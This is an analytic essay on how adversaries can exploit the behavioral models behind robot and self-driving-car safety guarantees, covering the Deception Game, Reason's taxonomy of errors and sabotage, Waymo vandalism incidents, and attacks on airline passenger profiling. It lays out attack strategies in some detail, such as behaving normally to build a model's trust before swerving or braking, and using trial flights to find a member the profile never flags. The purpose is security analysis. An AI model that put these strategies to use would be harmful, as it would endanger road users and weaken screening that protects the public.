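A robot that updates its belief more often has more time to respond once an attack begins. This helps when the harm takes several seconds to develop, such as when a person has to cross a room to reach a drone. More frequent updates don't change the 0.2% predicted before the first swerve. If the robot counted every observation twice, one swerve would raise its belief in the unconfident model to 99%, but a person would need only four ordinary steps, instead of eight, to earn the same trust.

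Detection also has a minimum delay. Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, calculated how quickly a confidence-aware predictor could become 90% sure that its model was wrong. In their simulation, a robot observed a person in a bookstore about every half second. When the robot started from even odds, the minimum time ranged from 0.9 to 2.7 seconds, depending on where the person stood. A person walking at the modeled speed of 0.6 m/s would cover about 0.5 to 1.6 m in that time. Detection took longest in cramped corners, where every available movement was compatible with the model, and longer still if the robot began with high confidence in its model. These times assume that the person moves in the most revealing way, which an adversary would avoid.

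Bajcsy and colleagues also calculated the longest time a robot might need to learn someone's intention. A self-driving car can then prepare for every intention until that time has passed. In their simulated intersection, an oncoming driver might turn left or go straight. Cars that committed to one prediction after a third of a second collided when they had started with the wrong belief, while cars that prepared for both intentions until the calculated time stayed about half a meter clear on average. But the calculation assumes that the driver takes only actions with a probability of at least 0.27 given the true intention. A driver who takes less likely actions could stay ambiguous for longer than the car has allowed for. Bajcsy and colleagues chose this limit so that the driver would eventually complete the maneuver. They note that allowing every action would cover a purely adversarial driver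 but make the estimate very conservative.

A floor on doubt acts before the swerve. If belief in the unconfident model can never fall below w, the predicted probability of a swerve is at least

$$0.1\,w + 0.001\,(1-w)$$

This reaches 1% when w is about 9%. With that floor, the planner would reject the risky path however long the person had behaved normally. Fisac and colleagues' drone has something close to a floor. Between observations, it moves its belief slightly toward an even split, because the model may fit the same person well at one time and badly at another. In the swerve example, redistributing 2% of the belief at each step would keep doubt at about 2%, and the predicted probability of the swerve would still be only 0.3%. Reaching 1% would require redistributing nearly 9% at each step. The robot would then stay cautious around everyone, losing much of the efficiency that learning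 was supposed to provide.

A planner can be unprepared for the worst case even when it has no confidence in its model of the person's goals. At β = 0 the model treats the person's movement as random, and random movement seldom takes anyone far in one direction. If the person picks one of twelve headings at each step, the probability of choosing the one that leads toward the robot three times in a row is 1 in 1,728, or 0.06%. A planner that discards paths with a probability below 1% could therefore ignore a straight dash at the robot. Preparing for such a dash requires a model of someone who is trying to reach the robot.

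### Planning against an opponent who manipulates beliefs

*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) models such an opponent. Its robot plans as if the other agent were trying to cause a crash and choosing movements to mislead the robot. In the main example, a self-driving car approaches a person crossing a highway who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. A pedestrian can cross at up to 2 m/s in either direction, and a Segway rider at up to 8 m/s in one direction. The car uses the person's movements to update its belief about which they are.

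Each state z of the game consists of the physical situation x and the car's current beliefs. Leaving out sensor noise and the requirement to reach a destination, the value of a state is

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\;\; \max_{\text{car's action}} \;\; \min_{\text{opponent's action in } \hat{U}(z)} V(z') \Big\}$$

Here g(x) is the current safety margin, which is negative after a crash, and z′ is the next state, including the car's updated beliefs. V(z) is the smallest margin that will occur if both sides play as well as they can. If V(z) is zero or more, the car has a strategy that keeps it safe. The set Û(z) contains every action available to any type that the car considers at least ε likely. If the car's belief in "Segway" falls below ε, the fast movements leave the set, and they return if the belief recovers.

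Because beliefs are part of the state, the car can plan actions that help it learn. In one simulated run, the person alternated between walking and Segway movements for 4.4 seconds to hide their type. The car steered left, which drew the person into a movement that revealed that they were a pedestrian. A pedestrian could not get back quickly enough to block the other side, so the car turned right and passed safely.

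The safety proof assumes that the opponent always acts within Û(z), which Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis. In a simplified version that they could solve almost exactly, the car had no failures in 1,000 trials when this assumption held. The car took 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 for a robust policy that guards against both types at all times. The car assumed that the opponent would act only as a type to which it gave at least 20% probability. When the opponent could act as a type with a probability as low as 5%, the failure rate rose to 3.3%, while the robust policy still had no failures.

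The full version has 18 dimensions, too many for an exact solution, so Hu and colleagues approximated both policies with reinforcement learning. This removes the formal guarantee, and it means that the robust policy can fail too:

| Opponent | Deception Game: failures | Deception Game: failures and timeouts | Robust policy: failures | Robust policy: failures and timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational person | 0.5% | 0.7% | 5.2% | 54.5% |
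| Adversary who stays within Û(z) | 5.7% | 5.9% | 22.3% | 84.6% |
| Adversary who may leave Û(z) | 36.4% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 84.4% |

The Deception Game is the better policy against an adversary who respects the inference hypothesis, but an adversary has no reason to respect it. The hypothesis assumes that no one will attack by behaving normally first. A Segway rider can do this by travelling at walking pace until the car's belief in "Segway" drops below ε, then accelerating. The game removes fast movements from the opponent's options once the belief is that low, so the car's strategy does not prepare for them.

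Breaking the hypothesis doesn't always lead to a crash. In one simulation the car began with a 92% belief that the person would not cross, and the person later made an abrupt movement outside Û(z), but the car updated its beliefs quickly enough to avoid a collision. Setting ε to zero would remove the hypothesis but also turn the Deception Game into the robust policy, which seldom finished within the ten seconds allowed.

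### Dropping the inference hypothesis

In *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, the same lead author later tried to certify this kind of system without assuming that its inference is correct (Hu, 2026). The car failed in 438 of 20,000 simulations of the highway crossing against a fixed adversary trained by reinforcement learning. This count implies, by a standard statistical bound, that at least 97.34% of such encounters are safe, with a one in 100,000 chance that the bound is wrong.

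Hu then trained a classifier to recognize starting situations in which the car's inference was likely to go wrong. The classifier rejected about 5% of starting situations. In 20,000 new runs from the remaining ones, the car failed 107 times, which raised the certified figure to 99.21%. Inference had gone wrong in 101 of the 107 failures, so mistaken beliefs were still the main cause.

Hu says the certificate holds only for this one opponent policy and is not a worst-case guarantee. He argues that testing against a highly exploitative opponent is still useful, because a less aggressive one should cause no more failures. That seems right for ordinary road users, but a different adversary might still mislead the car from a starting situation that the classifier accepted. In the first set of runs, the opponent acted outside the inferred set in only 475 runs (2.4%), and 338 of those ended in failure.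 An opponent who aimed for such failures might cause them far more often, and the certified percentage would no longer apply.

*Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) models a game in which an attacker moves toward a secret goal while a defender watches and decides where to place its defenses. The paper solves for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays its best strategy given its beliefs, and those beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule. The attacker randomly mixes direct and indirect routes, and the defender interprets each movement knowing that the attacker may have chosen it to mislead.

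A robot could reason in a similar way about the swerve. It would replace the unconfident model with the hypothesis that the person is an adversary who will behave normally until a swerve would cause a crash, and then swerve. Ordinary steps are equally likely from this adversary and from an ordinary person who fits the confident model, so they would no longer make the robot more confident that the person is ordinary. If it started with a 1% belief in the adversary, it would still have that belief after any number of ordinary steps. When a swerve would cause a crash, the robot would predict one with probability 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1.1%, and reject the risky path. With a starting belief of 0.5%, it would predict about 0.6% and accept the path. Rostobaya and colleagues' defender knows that it faces an attacker and is unsure only of the attacker's goal. A robot among strangers has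 to base its starting belief on something other than the person's behavior, because this kind of adversary gives no sign before the swerve.

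## Accidents, rule-breaking and deliberate harm

A robot's starting belief about adversaries should reflect how often dangerous behavior comes from malice and how often from error or impatience, because all three can produce the same rare action. A driver who brakes to a standstill on a clear highway may have hit the wrong pedal, may want to pick up a friend, or may be trying to make the car behind crash.

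### Errors, violations and sabotage

The psychologist James Reason sorts dangerous acts by what the person intended. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, he divides errors into slips, lapses and mistakes. In a slip (a failure of execution) or a lapse (a failure of memory), the person's actions do not go as planned. In a mistake, the actions go as planned but the plan is inadequate.

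In the next chapter, *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, Reason separates errors from violations. He describes most violations as "deliberate but non-malevolent": the person means to break the rule, but not to cause the harm that sometimes follows. Sabotage, which he also calls malicious circumvention, is rule-breaking by someone who intends the damage. It ranges from teenage vandalism to terrorism, and he leaves most of it outside the scope of his book. Applied to the standstill on the highway, with invented examples, the classification looks like this:

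| Source | Why the driver ahead brakes to a standstill |
|---|---|
| Slip | Reaches for the clutch and stamps on the brake |
| Lapse | Forgets to take an exit and stops on remembering it |
| Mistake | Takes a shadow for an obstacle |
| Violation | Stops in a traffic lane to pick up a friend |
| Sabotage | Wants the car behind to crash |

Some people commit violations to save effort, and some drivers speed because they enjoy it. Others can't do the job without breaking the rule. British Rail forbade its shunters to stand between wagons while an engine pushed them together, but some couplings were so short that shunters could connect them only at that moment. Reason lists saving time, excitement and showing skill among the benefits people weigh before a violation. He lists causing an accident among the drawbacks, but for a saboteur it is a benefit.

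### Who aims at the weak points

Errors follow patterns, and Reason calls it a myth that they occur unpredictably. Train drivers sometimes see a red signal as green because they are used to it being green, and British studies found that a very large share of the cases in which trains wrongly passed a signal happened at a small number of signals. A behavioral model can learn such patterns if it has enough data. The patterns depend on the driver and the place, and have little to do with how much room the car behind has left.

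An error therefore does harm only when it coincides with a weakness in the protected system. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) calls the probability that an isolated action gets through every layer of a highly protected system "vanishingly small". In *Human error*, Reason (2000) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. An accident usually happens only when the holes in many layers momentarily line up.

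Suppose a system has three independent layers of defense, and each is down 1% of the time, in periods of one second. All three are down in one second out of a million. Someone who makes a single dangerous error at a random moment therefore has a one in a million chance of causing an accident, which is about what the designers calculated. A saboteur who can see the state of the layers can wait for a second when all three are down, which comes about once every twelve days, so the layers only delay the attack.

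Safety improvements can likewise fail to prevent sabotage. In the earlier braking example, widening the gap from 10.5 m to 17.5 m would make collisions with ordinary leaders a thousand times rarer, but a leader who brakes at 9 m/s² could still cause one.

Violations fall between these cases. People who break rules often take account of what others will do, but they usually look for an action they can get away with, so they try to stay out of the failure set. When they end up in it, it is by mistake. Reason reports that habitual violators overestimate their control of risky situations and underestimate the chance of a bad outcome.

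### Hard cases

A useful test for deliberate harm is whether the person would still act the same way if they were sure that no harm or failure would follow. If they would, they are not a deliberate adversary, however reckless the action.

An impatient driver who cuts in front of an automated car is committing a violation. The driver easily passes the test, because they want the space and would lose far more time in a crash than the maneuver saves.

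Some pedestrians step in front of a self-driving car because they expect it to yield. Sellers writes in *Robotaxi hooligans* that Waymo's cars were known for years for giving way, until recent software made them more assertive. A behavioral model fitted to pedestrians around human drivers could badly underestimate how often people step in front of a car that reliably yields. Designers can correct this with new data, because these pedestrians are relying on the car to work and aren't looking for cases where it fails.

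The staged crash for insurance money is harder to classify, because the fraudster wants money and may bear the victim no ill will. But without the collision there is no claim, so the fraudster fails the test and counts as a deliberate adversary. Harm that someone merely foresees is different from harm that the plan requires. The US Coast Guard's *Violations*, a guide for accident investigators, uses Reason's definition of sabotage but illustrates it with ship's engineers who piped oily water straight into the sea because their pay depended on low maintenance costs. They knew they were polluting, but the plan would have worked just as well if the water had been clean. By Reason's definition, this seems closer to a violation for personal gain.

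A driver going the wrong way down a highway may have taken the wrong ramp by mistake or may want to die in a collision. Both kinds of driver are equally improbable under a model of ordinary traffic. But if an automated car moves aside, the lost driver has no reason to follow it, whereas a suicidal driver may steer toward it.

Pranksters seldom want a collision. Someone who puts a traffic cone in front of a car wants it to stop. Whether that stop belongs to the failure set depends on the safety specification. If the specification only rules out collisions, the car meets it by standing still. If it also requires the car to take its passengers out of danger, the same prank can make the system fail. An adversary can also cause disruption without breaking any rules. Reason describes railway crews who disrupted the timetable by following every regulation exactly.

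### Incidents with automated cars

Most of the deliberate interference recorded in 2025 and 2026 consists of stopping or damaging cars. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a man in Denver has repeatedly pulled his Toyota in front of Waymo's driverless taxis, boxed them in with traffic cones and thrown eggs at them. The cones work because the cars treat them as marking areas they must not enter. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) describes activists using a similar trick, disabling cars by putting cones on their hoods.

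The Denver man's motive is uncertain. His car is registered to a company that supplies vehicles to drivers for Lyft, a Waymo competitor, so he may be protecting his income, but he may also just enjoy stopping the cars. His motive doesn't affect the classification, because he puts out the cones to stop the Waymo car. Prosecutors declined to charge him, saying there was no damage, though a company representative put the total cost at about $2,000.

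Other incidents were more serious. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people spray-painted Waymos and set them on fire, according to L.A. Taco's *What Happens When a Waymo Gets Pulled Over in Los Angeles?* (2025). *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports an act of vandalism that left a passenger "helpless and in grave danger". The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car* describes an aggressor who was a man angry at robots. A car that stops for anyone in its path is easy to hold in place, and its passengers then depend on what the person outside does next.

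Deliberate crashes appear to be much rarer. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes of driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026, all serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag. Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time. In 48 cases, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and most of the 78 crashes seem to have been mistakes by other drivers. Only one looked intentional. An SUV cut in front of a Waymo, the Waymo stopped, and the SUV backed into it twice.

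The worst-case guarantee for car following would not have protected against this attack, because the SUV reversed into the car behind it. A car that had kept the full safe distance and stopped in time would still have been hit.

None of the review's categories includes a Waymo running into the back of a car that braked. This is some evidence that staged braking seldom caused serious crashes in those months. It is weaker evidence about how often people tried it, because the review left out attempts that injured nobody and set off no airbag. The review also relied on Waymo's own crash reports, in which intent is sometimes clear only because the driver repeated the action. If the SUV had backed into the Waymo once and driven off, readers of the report might have thought the driver had shifted into reverse by mistake.

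### Reading intent from behavior

Suppose that the driver ahead brakes hard in 1 in 1,000 innocent encounters and in half of hostile ones, and that 1 encounter in a million is hostile. (These figures are illustrative.) A billion encounters would then include 1,000 hostile ones, with 500 hard brakes among them. The innocent encounters would produce about a million hard brakes. After one hard brake, the chance that the driver is hostile is therefore about 500 in a million, or 1 in 2,000. Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

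$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}}_{\text{odds before}} \times \underbrace{\frac{0.5}{0.001}}_{\text{evidence}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{2{,}000}}_{\text{odds after}}$$

The hard brake is strong evidence of hostility because it multiplies the odds by 500, but the initial odds were tiny. A car that treated every driver who braked hard as an attacker would be wrong about 1,999 times in 2,000.

If the car could recognize the same driver in later encounters, the evidence would accumulate. Suppose that each driver is either hostile in every encounter or in none. If innocent hard brakes are independent of each other, each new one multiplies the odds by another 500, and three in a row leave little doubt. But some innocent drivers may brake hard out of habit. Reason warns that a violation the person finds rewarding becomes more likely each time, until it is part of that person's routine. Suppose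 that 1 innocent driver in 1,000 brakes hard in half of all encounters, and the others do so in 1 in 2,000. Innocent drivers as a whole still brake hard in about 1 encounter in 1,000, but the conclusion changes completely:

| Hard brakes in a row by the same driver | Chance of hostility if innocent hard brakes are independent | Chance of hostility if some innocent drivers do it habitually |
|---|---|---|
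| 1 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 2 | 20% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 99% | 1 in 1,000 |

If the population includes drivers who brake hard out of habit, the chance that a driver is hostile never rises above about 1 in 1,000, however many times that driver brakes hard. Habitual hard brakers are 1,000 times as common as hostile drivers and brake hard exactly as often, so seeing more hard braking does not help distinguish them.

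The car can still protect itself without knowing the other driver's intent. In the population with habitual drivers, a driver who brakes hard once has about a 50% chance of being a habitual one, and so about a 25% chance of braking hard again in the next encounter. That is enough reason to leave a larger gap after the first hard brake, though doing so can't protect the car from that first one.

Telling hostile drivers from habitual ones requires different evidence, such as whether someone brakes hard only in front of automated cars or changes lanes to stay in front of one. This usually means comparing many encounters, and a single car may meet the person only once. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that police believe one man was behind at least 30 incidents since September. In an earlier case, the San Francisco District Attorney accused a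 man of vandalizing Waymos 17 times over three days in June 2024, and the cars' cameras recorded every incident. He pleaded not guilty. Records shared across a fleet can help connect incidents and stop a repeat attacker, but they are much less useful against someone who changes vehicles or needs only one attempt.

General Motors received a US patent in 2025 for a way to judge a pedestrian's intent at a first encounter. *Responses to vulnerable road user's adversarial behavior* (Khamis, Tong and Burns, 2024) describes a system that rates nearby pedestrians as having no risk, low risk or high risk of adversarial behavior. One algorithm considers whether the car has the right of way, the crossing's signs or signals, and how long the pedestrian takes to cross. Two others compare the pedestrian's gestures and sounds with known adversarial patterns. The system combines the three results and chooses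 the car's response according to the risk level.

The patent documents an attempt to infer intent but is not evidence that the method works. Slow crossing is a weak sign of hostility, because people who are frail or distracted also cross slowly. Even an accurate classifier would produce mostly false alarms if hostile pedestrians were very rare. If 1 pedestrian in a million were hostile, and the classifier recognized 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others, about 1 in 11,000 flagged pedestrians would be hostile. Extra caution may still be warranted around a pedestrian who shouts and waves at the car. But an attacker who knows about the system has a reason to stay quiet and cross normally until the last moment.

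### Where engineering standards draw the line

Standards for automated driving mostly focus on whether behavior is foreseeable rather than on intent. The engineering standards body IEEE (2022) published IEEE 2846 for the safety models used in automated cars. The standard defines a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behavior of other road users in a set of scenarios, according to its scope statement, reproduced in IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*. The 2025 amendment, IEEE 2846a, has the same aim. IEEE 3321 (IEEE, 2025) recommends ways to choose values for these assumptions, update them as a situation develops and validate them.

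None of the three scope statements mentions malicious acts, but each warns that the document does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. Whether the assumptions cover a hostile driver therefore depends on the values a manufacturer chooses. As with the braking limit in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a value set at the physical limit of the car ahead covers hostile drivers too, while one that ordinary drivers rarely exceed does not.

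The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" could support either choice. Braking at the physical limit is foreseeable in that any driver can do it, but a manufacturer could argue that nobody reasonably expects it on an empty road. Frequency in past traffic seems a poor guide, because deliberate interference can become foreseeable very quickly. After 30 incidents in Denver, another one was clearly foreseeable, though almost no earlier traffic data would have contained anything like it.

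Two other standards treat safety and security separately. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, while ISO/SAE 21434 covers the cybersecurity of road vehicles. A hostile driver who brakes in front of an automated car does not fit easily into either standard. "Misuse" is an odd word for the actions of someone who isn't using the automated car, and the driver does not tamper with its software or electronics. If a manufacturer assigns misuse to its safety engineers and attacks to its security engineers, neither group may consider this kind of attack.

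## What the adversary has to know, and whether secrecy helps

A hostile driver who brakes in front of an automated car needs some idea of what the car is unprepared for. If manufacturers could hide this, probabilistic guarantees might be more reliable against adversaries than they have seemed so far. How well secrecy works depends on what adversaries can learn on their own.

### Five levels of knowledge

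The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning partly by what the attacker knows. A NIST presentation by Vassilev lists white-box, gray-box and black-box attacks. White-box attackers know a model's internal workings, black-box attackers see only how it responds, and gray-box attackers know something in between. For attacks on behavioral models, five levels of attacker knowledge are more useful.

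An adversary who has the full published behavioral model and the guarantee built on it can look up the rare actions and calculate which of them cause harm. In the earlier braking example, where the follower keeps a gap of 10.5 m at 20 m/s, the adversary would see that the guarantee covers braking only up to 6.1 m/s².

Someone with the system's code but no documentation can run it in a simulator and search for failures, as Lee did with the aircraft collision avoidance system. Aitel (2004) pointed out on a security mailing list that anyone with one copy of a program can attack it as often as they like.

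Some adversaries can't read a detector's code but can test how a copy responds. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) give the example of a spammer who opens an account with a public email service and sends it test messages. They prove that, for a broad family of detectors, the spammer can find an undetected message that needs close to the fewest possible changes. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features, and the spammer never has to reconstruct the detector. Their algorithms rely on binary search, which halves the remaining uncertainty with each query. In the braking example, seven queries would narrow the 6.1 m/s² limit from a range of 0 to 9 to within 0.1. The proof assumes that the detector never changes or randomizes its answers and that the adversary can submit any query. Researchers have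 also used black-box access to attack the motion predictors used for self-driving cars.

A driver can see the gap that the car behind leaves. If the driver also knows roughly how quickly that car responds and how hard it brakes, they can use the safe-distance formula to work out the 6.1 m/s² limit.

In *The Impact of Adversarial Knowledge on Adversarial Planning in Perimeter Patrol*, Agmon, Sadov and colleagues tested how much people learn by watching. The 68 players, all computer science students, tried to cross a perimeter patrolled by simulated robots. In one version, the robots never turned around, so they caught every intruder in 11 of the 12 segments between two robots and none in the remaining one. Players who saw only a still picture chose the unprotected segment 28% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. In a later stage, players could watch and make repeated attempts for three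 minutes. Fixed patrols caught at least 30% of attempts overall, but only 20% of those made after the first 30 seconds.

Anyone who has spent time on the road has a good idea of what drivers rarely do, and so of which actions a fitted model will give low probability. Publication adds little to this knowledge, and a manufacturer can't hide it, because it comes from the same public behavior as the training data. Improving the model doesn't help, since its probabilities should then be closer to what an experienced driver expects. Common sense is enough for an attack such as hard braking, but the near mid-air collisions that Lee found would be hard to guess.

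### Airline passenger screening

When the US government introduced the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS) in 1999, it kept the system's behavioral model secret. In *Carnival Booth*, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) pieced together how it worked from news reports, interviews and official documents. The software compared each passenger's ticket purchases with a profile based on past terrorist activity and gave the passenger a threat score. It flagged roughly the top 3–8% on each flight for extra screening, along with a few passengers chosen at random. Passengers could still tell whether they had been flagged, because staff searched flagged passengers' bags, questioned them or sent them to a separate line.

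Chakrabarti and Strauss argued that a terrorist group could exploit this as follows:

1. Send a member on a flight without weapons or any plan to do harm.
2. If the system flags that member, send another.
3. Continue until one member has flown several times without being flagged.
4. Send that member on the real attack.

Suppose that an airport has enough staff to search 8% of passengers thoroughly. If it picks them at random, every attacker has an 8% chance of a thorough search. If it uses the profile for 6% and picks 2% at random, a member whom the profile never flags has only a 2% chance. Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that a thorough search catches 75% of armed attackers and standard screening catches 25%. The chance of catching the attacker is then

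$$\text{random selection: } 0.75 \times 0.08 + 0.25 \times 0.92 = 29\%$$

$$\text{profile, member never flagged: } 0.75 \times 0.02 + 0.25 \times 0.98 = 26\%$$

A few trial flights can't prove that the profile will never flag someone, because the system ranks each passenger against the others on board. Chakrabarti and Strauss therefore simulated how many trial flights a group would need. The real scores were secret, so they tried several pairs of normal distributions. For a moderately effective profile, terrorists averaged 50 out of 100 and other passengers 30. For a highly tuned one, the averages were 70 and 20, and the standard deviation was 20 in both cases. Each trial flight carried 75 other passengers, and Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated 7,000 attacks for each distribution and each number of trial flights. The quality of the profile made little difference to the results. Once the group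 required four unflagged flights before attacking, the profile caught fewer attackers than random selection did, and at six the threat score had become useless.

The simulated group can keep recruiting until someone passes, which helps explain this last result. Under the highly tuned profile, only about one terrorist in six would score low enough to avoid being flagged on a typical flight, but the group attacks only with a member who does. A better profile makes the group search longer, which carries no penalty in the simulation.

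Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, replied with a model in which probing can backfire. Their attackers have a deterrence threshold, which is the lowest chance of success they will accept. If C is the probability that the profile flags an attacker, and standard and thorough screening catch the attacker with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then without random selection

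$$P(\text{success}) = (1-C)(1-p_1) + C(1-p_2)$$

In their example, C is 60%, p₁ is 20%, p₂ is 85%, and a lone attacker requires at least a 25% chance of success. Without a trial flight, the attacker's chance is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 41%, so the attack goes ahead. An attacker who takes a trial flight first has a 60% chance of being flagged. A flagged attacker gives up, because the chance of success is then only 15%. An unflagged attacker goes ahead and succeeds 80% of the time, so probing lowers the overall chance of a successful attack from 41% to 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%.

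The example depends on the attacker being alone and easily deterred. If a group has two members whose ratings are independent, the chance that at least one avoids a flag is 1 − 0.6² = 64%, and the chance of a successful attack rises to 51%. If the profile always gives both members the same rating, perhaps because the authorities know they are connected, the chance of success stays at 32%. A lone attacker who would accept a 15% chance goes ahead whatever a probe shows, so probing makes no difference. Martonosi and Barnett are right that Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed an unlimited supply of independently rated recruits, but on these figures two are enough to restore the advantage of probing.

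Both papers support better standard screening for everyone. Chakrabarti and Strauss calculate that if standard screening caught 40% of armed attackers instead of 25%, a system that chose passengers at random for thorough screening would catch 43% overall instead of 29%. In Martonosi and Barnett's model, a small improvement in standard screening raises the overall chance of catching an attacker by the same amount, provided that thorough screening improves equally. The same improvement in the profile raises that chance only in proportion to p₂ − p₁, the difference between the detection rates of thorough and standard screening. Better standard screening doesn't depend on predicting who is dangerous, so attackers can't avoid it by learning the profile.

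These attackers pass as probable travelers instead of acting improbably. But like the driver who brakes to a standstill, they strike where a fitted model has led the defender to take fewer precautions. The airport screens passengers with low scores less thoroughly, and the follower leaves no room for braking that its model rates very unlikely. In both cases, relying on the prediction can make it fail, because the reliance gives the adversary a reason to prove it wrong. The pedestrian who walks normally until a robot relies on its model, and then swerves, uses both strategies in turn.

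### The case for publishing

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key stays secret, and its users can change it at will. Kerckhoffs reasoned that if too many people held a system that required secrecy, any engagement involving one of them could compromise it. His reasoning applies well to a fleet of automated cars, since each car carries a copy of the software and someone may take a car apart.

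A behavioral model, though, has nothing like a key that an army can replace after a leak. If a manufacturer's model leaks, it can fit a new one, but the new model will have much the same rare actions because ordinary drivers will still seldom stop dead on a clear highway. A design that follows Kerckhoffs's principle would therefore have to stay safe against an adversary who knows what those actions are.

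Publication also lets outsiders look for weaknesses. *Locks and Full Disclosure* argues that when officials keep antiterrorism measures secret, the public they answer to can't judge whether the measures work. The Justice Department's periodic reviews of CAPS were meant to check the profile for discrimination, not for ways a group could evade it. Chakrabarti and Strauss described the evasion in a paper for a university course.

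Disclosure may also tell wrongdoers little they don't already know. *Is it harmful to discuss security vulnerabilities?* quotes an 1853 book on locks, which recalls that some people objected to press reports on how London milk was adulterated, because the reports might teach others the trick. The book's answer is that "milkmen knew all about it before". This argument is persuasive for hard braking but less so for failures that take a long computer search to find.

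Another argument for publishing is that outsiders could check a proof of safety without trusting the company, or the AI system, that produced it. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a safety guarantee can take the form of a proof certificate. *Provably safe systems* (2023) points out that finding a proof is much harder than checking it, and that the checking program could be only a few hundred lines long. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed formal verifier can certify every safe behavior beyond a certain complexity. It recommends giving each decision its own proof, which a checker can verify efficiently.

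A valid proof is of limited use to a regulator who can't see its premises. The premises of a probabilistic guarantee include the behavioral model, and the regulator needs to know which braking rates the guarantee leaves out. If the company publishes that information, a hostile driver can use it too. A worst-case guarantee is much safer to publish, because knowing that a car is safe behind any vehicle that brakes at up to 9 m/s² helps only a driver who can brake harder or attack in some other way.

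### The case for secrecy

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) argues that secrecy works best against a first attack and poorly when attackers can easily probe a defense and learn from each attempt. In Swire's account, disclosure helps defenders most when many independent users have to protect their own systems. It helps less in a military setting, where commanders can improve defenses without telling outsiders.

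A robotaxi company has something in common with both. It can update all its cars itself, so it doesn't need to announce a weakness to fix it. But its cars drive in public, where anyone can test them. Road tests take time, may injure the tester and leave camera recordings. If the company publishes its code, an adversary can avoid these problems by trying millions of maneuvers in private. Swire replied to Aitel that attackers can't always run a program repeatedly, for instance when it runs on someone else's system. Keeping the code secret preserves that obstacle for a robotaxi company's attackers.

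Publication is also riskier when thousands of cars run the same software, because a maneuver that defeats one copy will probably defeat the others in the same situation. The company can send a correction to every car, but some corrections have drawbacks. To guard against hard braking, for example, the cars have to leave a larger gap in all traffic. It seems reasonable to keep a newly discovered weakness secret while engineers work on it if finding it took an extensive search, but secrecy is much less useful for weaknesses that a driver could guess.

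### Randomized responses

A defender can publish a randomized strategy and still keep the adversary uncertain, because the adversary learns the odds but not the outcome of the next draw. In this respect each draw works like a fresh key in Kerckhoffs's scheme. In the patrol example, Agmon and colleagues compared robots that never turn around with robots that turn around at random, at a rate chosen to protect the weakest segment as well as possible:

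| Patrol | Average chance of catching an intruder | Chance at the weakest segment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 92% | 0% |
| Randomized | 58% | 43% |

An intruder who knows how the patrol works can always get past a fixed one, but faces a 43% chance of capture by a randomized one even at the best available spot. Randomizing lowers the average chance of capture, because turning around wastes time. Agmon and colleagues prove that the fixed patrol is best against an intruder who knows nothing and picks a spot at random.

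Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, asked whether defenders need to know if attackers are watching. They studied games in which a defender assigns guards to targets and an attacker chooses one target. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used software based on such games to place checkpoints and dog patrols. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that, if any guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it, the best randomized strategy against an attacker who observes it is also a best response to one who doesn't. The defender then doesn't need to hide the odds that each target is guarded. This result can fail when an attacker can strike several targets at once.

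Randomization doesn't help if the adversary sees the outcome before acting. A car that chose at random between following gaps of 10.5 m and 21.1 m would gain little, because the driver ahead could look in the mirror and brake only when the gap was short. A random choice made at the last moment is more useful. If a car can safely pass on either side of someone blocking its path, it could pick a side at random, and the person would guess wrong half the time if they had to commit to a side beforehand.

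A randomized defense is also vulnerable to an attacker who can easily retry. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, point out that a defense that stops each independent attempt with probability p stops all N attempts with probability pᴺ. At p = 0.9, it stops all of ten attempts only 35% of the time. A fixed defense gives the same answer every time, so repeating a failed attack achieves nothing. Lucas and colleagues tested this with an image classifier that adds random noise to its input and takes a majority vote. Against an attacker who kept resubmitting the same image, it was less robust than a version that always used the same noise.

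Repeating queries can also help adversaries learn about a randomized defense. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), random answers misled a simulated attacker who trusted each one, but an attacker who repeated every query and ignored inconsistent answers did better. Some randomization schemes hinder this kind of learning more than others, according to research reviewed in *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017).

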